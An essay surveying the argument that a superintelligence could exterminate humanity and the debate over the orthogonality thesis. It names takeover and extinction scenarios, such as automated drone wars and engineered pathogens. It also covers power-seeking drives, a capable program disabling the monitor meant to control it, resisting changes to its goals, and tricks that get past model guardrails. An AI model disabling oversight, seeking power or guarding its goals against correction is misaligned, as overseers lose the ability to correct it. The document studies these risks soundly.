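# Whether superintelligence could easily exterminate humanity, and whether intelligence implies friendliness

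## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of thought. Nobody has built one, though the leading AI companies are trying to. A common argument is that a superintelligence need not care about people, however intelligent it is, and that if it didn't, it could easily destroy them. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated this argument for decades, mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 it made headlines.

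On 8 September Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was leaving his research job at Anthropic. He had worked there and, before that, at OpenAI for three years in total. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his reason for alarm, which is that superhuman systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In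 Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he calls the risk from present models low and says he worries about an AI that builds a smarter version of itself. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how the killing would happen.

Critics first objected to the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one, so a percentage from a senior researcher sounds more expert than it can be. Some older figures support Gold's objection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and 10% when the question named loss of control over AI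 as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have received the lower estimate. Estimates like these are probably a better measure of how worried people are than of any frequency.

The insiders also did not all predict the same event. Hubinger spoke of all humans dying, while his colleague Samuel Marks spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence if companies build one without better alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that "most people could die". Loss of control, the death of most people and the death of everyone are different outcomes, and evidence for one can be far from enough to establish a worse one.

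The worry is much older than either company. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and thought it might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". In a better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the next sentence, in which Good calls this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to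 tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not elaborate on that condition. Others had the same fear, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, but Eliezer Yudkowsky built a research programme on it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's explosion and ask how to keep it from ending in catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

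### The six steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Intelligence does not ensure friendliness.
3. This system's goals are in fact unfriendly.
4. Those goals give the system a reason to kill people, or to take what they need to live.
5. The system can overpower humanity.
6. The system can kill everyone.

Most published versions are shorter. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument with two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligence poses an existential risk. This covers steps 1, 2 and 5, which may be enough to show that there is *a* risk, but without steps 3, 4 and 6 it gives no idea of how large the risk is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's version, which *A Review of the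 Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out premise by premise, gives much more detail on the middle steps. It goes from advanced capability, through goals that differ from the intended ones after training, to systems that seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Because it ends there, it needs no counterpart to step 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that grew up around Yudkowsky, argues for the full claim. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

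Numbering the steps also shows that people who reject the conclusion may have little else in common. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes step 1. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he says the systems that frighten Anthropic's staff are ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry it out. He does not believe that these can become superintelligent on their own, though he thinks they can do a great deal of harm without superintelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh is willing to suppose that superintelligence exists, but he disputes later steps. In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), he replies to step 5 that intelligence is not the same thing as power, and to step 6 that a new virus is remarkably unlikely to kill everyone. A breakthrough in AI capabilities would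 answer Newport's objection but not Walsh's.

### What the words mean

A system that outdid the best people at virology, programming, negotiation and military planning alike would count as a superintelligence, whether or not it was conscious. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero don't count, even though they beat every human at chess and Go, because their abilities don't extend beyond the board. MIRI instead defines superintelligence as an AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Including military capacity makes step 5 close to true by definition, so anyone who doubts that intelligence alone wins wars has to question step 1 instead, and ask whether such an AI will exist. A definition based only on thinking ability keeps the question of whether a superintelligence will exist separate from the question of whether it could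 win a war.

In step 2, "intelligence" usually means instrumental intelligence, a narrower notion that covers skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, whatever the end is. The driving skill that gets an ambulance through heavy traffic, for example, would also help a getaway driver. Müller and Cannon doubt that a superintelligence would be intelligent only in this sense, and this bears directly on step 2.

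A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Someone saving up to visit a sister abroad wants her company for its own sake and the money only to buy the ticket. An AI whose final goal is to prove theorems might likewise want computers and electricity to help it do so. Step 4 depends on this distinction, because an AI could have a reason to kill people without having their deaths as a final goal, if they stood between it and something it wanted or were using that thing themselves.

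A friendly system acts so that human beings survive and fare well, whatever its reasons, while a benevolent system cares about human welfare for its own sake. A medical AI that treats patients because their recovery matters to it is benevolent. A trading AI that leaves people in peace because it profits from their business is friendly but not benevolent, and will presumably stay friendly for as long as their business is profitable. Benevolence is only one possible reason for friendliness, so an argument that a superintelligence would lack benevolence does not by itself show that it would be dangerous. An unfriendly system also need not be hostile. The central thesis of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is that a catastrophe requires no consciousness, hostility or intention to do harm.

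To overpower humanity is to gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. An AI could do this without killing anyone if it ran every army, power grid and factory, and nobody could switch it off or replace it. To exterminate humanity is to cause the death of every human being, either deliberately, for example with engineered diseases, or as a side effect, for example by covering the world's farmland with machinery. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction and add a third outcome between the two, an irreversible collapse in which some people survive but civilisation cannot recover. They say each outcome needs its own argument. Extinction is harder to establish than extreme harm because populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some people may adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

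### Three measures of "easily"

The claim that a superintelligence could *easily* exterminate humanity might mean that the attempt would be likely to succeed, that it would take little time and few resources, or that human resistance would hardly affect the result. An attempt can be easy in one of these senses but not in another. A burglar who tries an unlocked house at noon will probably succeed within minutes and without tools, but a barking dog can stop him. An army besieging a town that has no hope of relief will take it whatever the defenders do, but it may need two years and ten thousand soldiers.

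"With little effort" is a claim about time and resources, and for the victims it may be the least important of the three. A slow extermination that nobody can stop still kills everyone. Slowness helps only if people notice in time and can act, so the question is again whether they can resist. Walsh's case rests largely on such resistance. He argues that an AI bent on covering the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits, public outcry and activists in front of the bulldozers. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who tell a detailed story of an AI takeover, think it is about as obvious that humanity would lose as that a person would lose at chess to a strong program.

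Hubinger's 10% does not measure ease in any of these senses. Someone could be certain that an unfriendly superintelligence would win within a week and still arrive at 10% overall, because they doubt that anyone will build one this decade or that its goals will be unfriendly.

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose that someone does build a superintelligence, so that step 1 holds, and that each of the five remaining steps has a probability of 0.8. These numbers are invented. Each step is likely on its own, but the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If each step has a probability of 0.95 instead, the chance rises to about 0.77. Whether the conclusion is probable therefore depends on whether each step is merely likely or nearly certain. A single weak step can also make the conclusion improbable. With four steps at 0.95 and the fifth at 0.1, the result is about 0.08, so a critic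 who has a really good objection to one step does not need any others. A forecast for the coming decade must also include the chance of step 1 in that time. If that chance is 0.5, the totals of 0.33 and 0.77 drop to about 0.16 and 0.39.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of a step on the assumption that all the steps before it hold:

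P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Multiplying the probabilities of steps 2 and 3 counts the same doubt twice unless the figure for step 3 assumes that step 2 is true. Step 2 is a general thesis and step 3 is about one system. If that system's goals are unfriendly, then intelligence did not ensure friendliness, so step 3 can be true only if step 2 is. If someone gives step 2 a probability of 0.8 and, assuming it is true, gives step 3 a probability of 0.8 as well, their probability of an unfriendly superintelligence is 0.64. If they then enter 0.64 for step 3 and multiply by 0.8 for step 2, they get 0.51, because they have counted their doubt about step 2 twice.

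Later steps also tend to become more likely once the earlier ones are granted. An AI that has already gained lasting control has all the time it needs and nobody left to stop it, so it is more likely to be able to kill everyone than an AI starting from a single data centre. A sceptic who ignores this can make any conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. A believer can make the opposite mistake by judging the story as a whole and finding every step more credible because the ending is vivid.

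### Routes that skip a step

Even a perfect estimate of the product would not give the probability that AI causes human extinction, because AI could cause it in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the possibilities into five categories: unintended killing, and intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The six-step argument covers only some of these cases.

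In their story about states, governments program "red lines" into fleets of automated drones. One border violation triggers a counterattack that crosses a more serious red line, and the exchange grows into a war that machines keep fighting as the people die. This scenario requires neither superintelligence nor a system with unfriendly goals of its own, so it doesn't depend on steps 1 to 3. In their story about an institution, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a lethal pathogen and tries, but fails, to use a vaccine it has withheld as a bargaining chip. In their slower, unintended case, robots with legal rights of their own take over the economy, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. An AI that does intend to kill people could also skip a step, because it might exterminate them by secretly spreading a disease,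 without ever having controlled them.

Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. They also count a future as omnicidal if "almost all" humans die, which is a looser standard than step 6 sets. Still, the stories show that an objection could defeat the six-step argument without ruling out every such future. For example, a proof that every superintelligence would be benevolent would break the argument at step 2 but would not rule out the drone scenario.

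## The thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal

Step 2 of the argument, that intelligence does not ensure friendliness, usually rests on a broader claim, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" and thinks that possible agents can combine them freely. Orthogonal here means independent. Bostrom also writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

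His examples of final goals are deliberately odd. An AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has since become the standard example of an unfriendly superintelligence. It turns the planet and the people on it into paperclips because their bodies contain matter it can use, not because it hates them.

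The words "more or less" allow exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He rules out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also rules out goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent would need twenty years to consult. These exceptions weaken the six-step argument only slightly, because the goal of covering the Earth with factories is easy to state and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

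The thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom means only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at working out how to achieve goals. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would grasp and obey, a superintelligence might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

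A wider definition of intelligence would not make anyone safer, even if the narrow one can look like a trick. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, that a machine able to enclose a star and harvest its energy has that power whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. Müller and Cannon have a subtler objection. They think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in a general sense to predict that a superintelligence would escape human control, but in the narrower, instrumental sense to claim that intelligence can go with any goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument survives once the two senses are kept apart. The disagreement depends largely on whether general intelligence includes an ability to judge one's own final goals, and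 whether there are moral truths that such judgement could discover.

### Five claims that share a name

People who defend or attack "orthogonality" often have different claims in mind.

- A highly intelligent mind with an arbitrary goal is logically possible.
- People, or machines that people build, could actually make such a mind.
- Pursuing an odd goal involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.
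- Among the minds that come to exist, intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated.
- A superintelligence would probably have unfriendly goals.

Bostrom's thesis is that any level of intelligence can logically go with any goal. He says in a footnote that this does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. Armstrong defends a claim about which combinations people could make. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that odd goals add no difficulty to creating an intelligent agent.

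Even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, some combinations could be much more common than others. A person of any height can have almost any income, yet taller people earn somewhat more on average. Intelligence and friendliness could be related in the same way. The possibility of unfriendly goals also doesn't make them likely. Some arguments try to show that they are likely by counting the possible goals and comparing how many are friendly.

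Step 2 requires that people could build some superintelligence with unfriendly goals. In one respect this is much weaker than Bostrom's thesis. If no superintelligence could want to count sand, but one could want to raise a company's share price even if people died as a result, orthogonality would be false but step 2 would still be true. In another respect step 2 is stronger. A mind that nobody could ever build would not threaten anyone, so step 2 requires that people could build the mind, not just that it is logically possible.

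Step 3 claims that unfriendly goals are likely, and the other four claims do not establish this. No step requires intelligence and goals to be statistically unrelated. If more intelligent systems tended to be kinder, with some exceptions, step 2 would still hold but step 3 would be less probable. Step 2 also does not require the strong form of the thesis, though that form matters for step 5. If an odd goal made a system worse at planning, friendly systems would have an advantage over unfriendly ones and might be able to restrain them.

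### Hume, and how the thesis could do without him

The oldest argument for orthogonality comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Somebody who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, his view answers critics who say that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to believe that killing people is wrong, and that this belief would stop it from killing. The belief would stop the AI only if it also cared about doing right, and being good at forming true beliefs doesn't make it care.

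Hume also noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Yudkowsky uses this gap for the more modest purpose of arguing that a mind can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce, which is a question of fact, without any view about whether paperclips are good. A paperclip maximiser could therefore choose what to do without ever consulting morality, and it need not be mistaken about morality to do so.

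Many philosophers reject Hume's theory of motivation, so Bostrom gives three reasons why orthogonality might hold even if Hume was wrong. First, even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent could have desires strong enough to override them, just as a smoker can sincerely believe she ought to quit and still light another cigarette. Second, a highly intelligent agent might not have those motivating beliefs. Third, someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires, so a theory of how beliefs motivate people wouldn't apply to it.

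The appeal to overriding desires seems the best of these, because people act on such desires every day. A critic could answer that smokers suffer from weakness of will and that a superintelligence would have less of it, but an agent whose strongest desire is for paperclips isn't being weak when it acts on that desire. It is harder to accept that an AI might never form moral beliefs if it has to predict people, since it would need to follow their moral arguments well enough to foresee where they lead. Bostrom's appeal to an alien mind takes most of the conclusion for granted, because it works only if builders could make such a system pursue any goal they liked.

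### A planner that ranks plans by any score

A simple planner predicts what each available plan would lead to and ranks the plans by expected score. It picks the plan π with the highest E[U | π], where U is the score it gives each outcome and E[U | π] is the average score it expects from following π.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose such a planner has a million dollars and three plans. It can spend the money on a clinic that would treat 5,000 patients. It can build a large factory and keep all the paperclips. Or it can build a smaller factory, sell the paperclips and spend the profits on a clinic. The planner gives the smaller factory a 70% chance of making a profit, which would pay to treat 10,000 patients. Otherwise the clinic gets no money, so this plan would treat 7,000 patients on average.

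| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a clinic directly | 0 | 5,000 |
| Build a large factory | 40 million | 0 |
| Build a small factory, spend the profits on a clinic | 25 million | 7,000 |

The planner chooses the small factory if U is the number of patients treated, and the large one if U is the number of paperclips. It makes the same predictions with the same skill in both cases. The planner with the medical goal even uses its knowledge of paperclip manufacture, since selling paperclips is its best way of helping patients.

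With better judgement, the planner studies the paperclip market, finds it crowded and lowers its estimate of the small factory's chance of a profit to 40%. This reduces that plan's expected number of patients to 4,000, so the planner with the medical goal switches to funding the clinic directly. The planner with the paperclip goal still builds the large factory. Greater intelligence has changed one choice without changing either goal.

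An opponent might object that if the vast range of possible minds makes any goal possible, it must also include minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which nobody expects a superintelligence to believe. Yudkowsky accepts that the number of possible minds by itself supports only a very weak version of the thesis, but he thinks goals differ from arithmetic. Replacing patients with paperclips in the planner's score leaves all its predictions unchanged, while bad arithmetic would spoil its predictions about both.

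Yudkowsky's best-known argument for the strong form begins with an alien who comes to Earth and credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. They would study metallurgy, build factories and keep themselves fed. Arbital's entry concludes that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as people who wanted them for the money. There are some goals no one could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd at the same time, but the difficulty then comes from the goal itself.

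A very intelligent paperclip maximiser would study electromagnetism, for example, even if the subject itself did not interest it, because it would see, as we can, that electromagnetism helps to make paperclips. Its lack of curiosity therefore need not make it fall behind more curious rivals.

The alien's customers want the money for other things, so the bargain makes sense to them, whereas the maximiser wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky concedes that the strong form of the thesis would be false if a mind could go on wanting paperclips only by failing to see how pointless they are. His example makes a good case that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for anything else. It is less clear whether a mind that understands itself would keep such a goal, although it would have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals (goal-content integrity).

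### What people could build

Armstrong tries to show in stages that someone could build a superintelligent version of the planner, which a table with three plans doesn't establish. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal its designers give it but would need impossible amounts of computing power. Suppose an agent like AIXI, with some goal G, tried to design a practical machine that would pursue G in the real world. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G must think this agent would fail. They must also think that a human society would fail, even if it were desperate to build the machine and had a million years and enormous resources.

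Armstrong lists seven consequences of denying orthogonality and calls them all extraordinarily strong claims. He admits, though, that the other six follow from the first, which is that no efficient real-world agent could have goal G. The list shows how much a critic has to deny, but it amounts to a single argument.

The evidence is better for machines about as capable as people. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, so if engineers could copy a human brain in software, they could make an AI with any goal that some person has had. Armstrong extends the argument beyond human goals by pointing out that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. A programmer could build a similar threat into an AI, using a simple monitor that measures progress towards the goal G and punishes the rest of the program when progress is slow. This might well work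 at human level, but a much more intelligent program would presumably look for a way to disable the monitor, since its final goal would still be to avoid punishment.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because the process that produces one might never arrive at certain goals. He finds it fairly plausible that some kinds of goal are out of reach, but very unlikely that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, because this would have to happen even when designers knew about the convergence and were trying to prevent it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Even if designers are bad at giving AI the goals they intend, their mistakes would tend to produce a variety of goals, and nobody has explained why all of them would be kind.

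His best argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Suppose someone builds one and connects it to a human-level AI with goal G. This AI asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that best serves G. Together they act as a superintelligence with goal G. The two machines split the jobs that the planner in the table does alone. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence must have good goals therefore has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why it would refuse to help.

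Perhaps a critic's better reply is that the Oracle could refuse to answer, since a benevolent Oracle might see where the questions were heading. The human-level partner could also fail to think of the best options, unless it asked the Oracle for those too. Armstrong says his arguments cannot prove the thesis for machines that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. Step 2 requires only that one unfriendly goal is possible, not every goal, and the serial killers on his list are already examples of several.

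### From intelligence to good conduct

Defenders of orthogonality argue that intelligence is compatible with bad goals. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) instead consider three ways intelligence could make an AI treat people well. The AI might see that good treatment serves its other goals, it might have a lasting disposition to be kind even when kindness no longer benefits it, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately bring it about.

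Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's view, given in a talk, that treating others well benefits an agent when they can monitor, reward and punish it. A shopkeeper who cheats his customers, for example, will lose them. People may not be able to monitor or punish a superintelligence, and Fox compared them to horses, whose treatment depends on what humans want from them. Like the trading AI, such an AI might be friendly for a while without being benevolent.

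An AI that valued human welfare for its own sake would be more reliable, but Fox saw no reason to expect intelligence alone to produce that value. A simple goal could lead an AI to use up things that people need. A complex goal would not be much safer, he argued, because only a tiny share of the ways to arrange the world's atoms would let humans survive. He also doubted that an AI would become benevolent through learning. People sometimes change their values because their goals conflict, and he expected a superintelligence to have no such conflicts.

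Cannon (not the co-author of Müller and Cannon) agrees that designers should not rely on benevolence to appear by itself, but he challenges several of the arguments. He points out that the animal rights movement has grown even though horses cannot punish anyone. Ordinary computer programs already balance competing goals, so he sees no reason why a superintelligence would have only one. He also asks whether an AI would deserve to be called superintelligent if it destroyed the conditions for pursuing its own goal, for instance by wrecking the world in which it was trying to win at chess.

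Cannon's example of horses supports his argument less than he thinks. The animal rights movement shows that powerful beings can come to care about weak ones, but its supporters already had human sympathies, and the dispute is about where those sympathies come from. His point about self-defeating plans is sound but limited. A clever AI would protect whatever its goal requires, but if the goal is winning chess games, it would need a board and an opponent, and the opponent could be a machine rather than a human.

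### Whether knowledge and values come apart

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that real minds keep predictions and scores separate, as the table did. When an animal tastes a bitter berry and spits it out, the taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it may be poisonous. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest, rather than recording a neutral scene to be evaluated later. On this account, a mind uses its values to pick out what is relevant, so a mind without the right values would be overwhelmed by irrelevant detail rather than being a brilliant planner with strange goals.

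Heylighen connects this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI that no system can examine everything that might follow from its actions. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. The planner in the table works because somebody else chose its three plans. A planner that had to list every possible plan, predict the results and then score them would never finish.

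Heylighen is right that any workable planner needs a sense of relevance, but what is relevant depends on the planner's goal. AlphaZero has learned which moves deserve attention, so it doesn't need to examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and what it learned is useful only for winning. A paperclip maximiser would need a similar sense of what matters for making paperclips. He anticipates this objection and argues that rules of thumb like those of chess players don't carry over easily to other problems. That may be so, but an AI devoted to human health would have to search the same open-ended world, so the difficulty gives benevolent planners no particular advantage.

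Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they learn from human writing and so absorb human values together with human knowledge. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production has zero probability of suggesting human flesh as raw material, even if it knows a way to use it, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation of the text.

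Zero is hard to reconcile with the rest of Heylighen's paper, which also discusses users who ask for bomb-making instructions, the guardrails that developers install to make models refuse, and the tricks that get around them. If a trick can make a model help with a bomb, then the model's knowledge can serve a goal that conflicts with its acquired values. Knowledge and values may be linked, but evidently not so closely that the values always control how the knowledge is used.

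Heylighen makes a better case against the strong form. He says that forcing a language model to serve a single goal would cut off seemingly unrelated lines of thought, making the model less creative and so less intelligent. Yudkowsky's answer about electromagnetism applies here too, but only to an agent that is already clever enough to see which detours will help. During training, a single-minded system might be at a disadvantage. But an unfriendly system need not be single-minded. Conquerors have had families, hobbies and religious scruples. Heylighen also finds knowledge and values most closely interwoven in evolved minds, yet he says selection made those minds selfish. He trusts AI largely because it did not evolve to compete for resources. That is a reason to doubt step 3, but it has little to do with whether values and knowledge can be separated.

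The philosopher Nick Land argues against orthogonality. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to preserve itself, gather resources and become more capable. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called these tendencies basic AI drives. Most people treat them as means, but Land thinks they are the only real ends. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) quotes his claim that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and his reason, which is that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones. On this view, altruism and honour evolved as aids to spreading genes. Land thinks an intelligence that understood this would stop serving arbitrary goals and pursue its own growth instead, and he expects such minds to outcompete the others.

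Land's reason counts against his own view. If nature turns means into ends by exaggerating them, then the new ends exist, wherever they came from. A couple who adopt a child may owe their tenderness to genes that spread because parents looked after their own offspring, but they don't love the child as a means of spreading genes. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purposes, nothing obliges him to choose intelligence over human happiness, and he chooses human happiness. The competitive argument isn't decisive either, because a paperclip maximiser that saw the advantage of greater intelligence would pursue it first and make the paperclips later. Even if Land were right, a superintelligence that wanted only to become more intelligent would have no more reason to care about people than one that wanted paperclips, so his view gives no reason to worry less about extinction.

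In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) takes a position between Land and Yudkowsky. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and what she calls the diagonality thesis, the view that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence grows. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change values, though not towards one shared endpoint, and that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

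One of Taylor's arguments is based on the fact that perfectly consistent preferences require more computation than any real mind can do. A simple agent may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, so a trader could keep charging it a penny to swap each drink for the one it prefers. Agents will tend to remove such loops as they get smarter, which changes their preferences. This counts against the idea that intelligence and values are unrelated. But consistency restricts the form of preferences much more than their content. A perfectly consistent agent can still want paperclips, and Taylor herself uses this point to argue against diagonality.

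Taylor uses decision theory to argue that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. An agent that follows standard decision theory scores each action *a* by adding up P(w) × U(a, w) over all possible worlds w, where P(w) is the probability it gives to w and U(a, w) is how much it values the result of *a* in w. Suppose an agent thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. If we double the probability of rain and halve the value of everything that happens when it rains, each product stays the same. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one multiplies every action's score by the same number, so the agent makes the same choices as before. An observer therefore could not tell from those choices whether the agent expects more rain or cares more about rainy days.

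Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it does seem to confuse what an observer can tell about a machine with how the machine works. A designer who writes a planner with separate code for its predictions and its score knows which is which. She would reply that such crude divisions tend to break down in powerful systems, because processes inside them can develop aims of their own and take over. That is a reason to doubt that designers can keep control of a goal, but not a reason to expect the new aims to be kinder.

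Taylor's argument from changing concepts is harder to answer. A goal has to be stated in terms of some picture of the world, and intelligent minds revise their pictures. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and then learns physics so advanced that its best description of the world no longer mentions ordinary objects. It has to decide whether a microscopic or simulated paperclip counts. Different answers amount to different goals, and the original goal may not determine which is correct. Taylor largely accepts the example of the alien who pays for paperclips, but notes that cleverer people would likewise revise their beliefs about which aliens pay and what those aliens would accept as a paperclip.

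Taylor guesses intuitively that intelligence and values are only three degrees away from full convergence, though she admits it is unclear what that number measures. She doesn't claim that the change in values would make a superintelligence good. In a comment on her post, Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever so long as superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match what people want. That seems right for step 2. Only a drift towards human welfare in particular would refute that step, and obliqueness gives no reason to expect one.

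Paul Christiano commented on Arbital's entry on orthogonality that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. He thought that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might have a basic advantage, and that only some goals might be stable in very powerful machines. If so, he thought human values were much more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips.

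## Whether a superintelligence would recognise moral truth and change its goals

Greater intelligence could change an agent's goals without making them kinder. Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, have a reason to expect a change for the better. If it is a fact that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, a mind far cleverer than ours ought to be able to work that out, and it might then stop. This argument depends on four premises.

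1. There are moral facts.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Whoever grasps a moral fact is moved to act on it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would prevail over its other goals.

Häggström, who is sceptical, calls a similar package of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute every part of it. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) finds the package plausible enough to give the orthogonality thesis only about a 50% chance of being true. On this view, a being ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The blogger still gives AI an 8% chance of ending humanity, but thinks people who are 99% sure of doom should lower their estimate to about 50% if they find the philosophy plausible.

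The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who, as Müller and Cannon summarise him, held that more rational beings have better insight into what is moral and stronger motivation to do it. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that if Kant was right and Hume was wrong, people would have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but those values would improve as the machine became more rational. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog suggests that Kant's claim might apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it is after without having any of these.

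### Discovering moral facts and acting on them

The argument that a superintelligence would recognise moral truth and change its goals needs both moral realism and motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Leonard Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower. The survey doesn't settle whether either view is true.

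The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability of moral realism at 85%, then raises it to 92.5% with a wager. If there are no moral facts, the wager goes, nothing matters, so nobody need worry about that case. The blogger gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right, which removes half of the remaining 15%. But the wager is about what people should care about, and it doesn't affect what an AI would do. If there are no moral facts, an AI cannot discover any, and it could still kill people.

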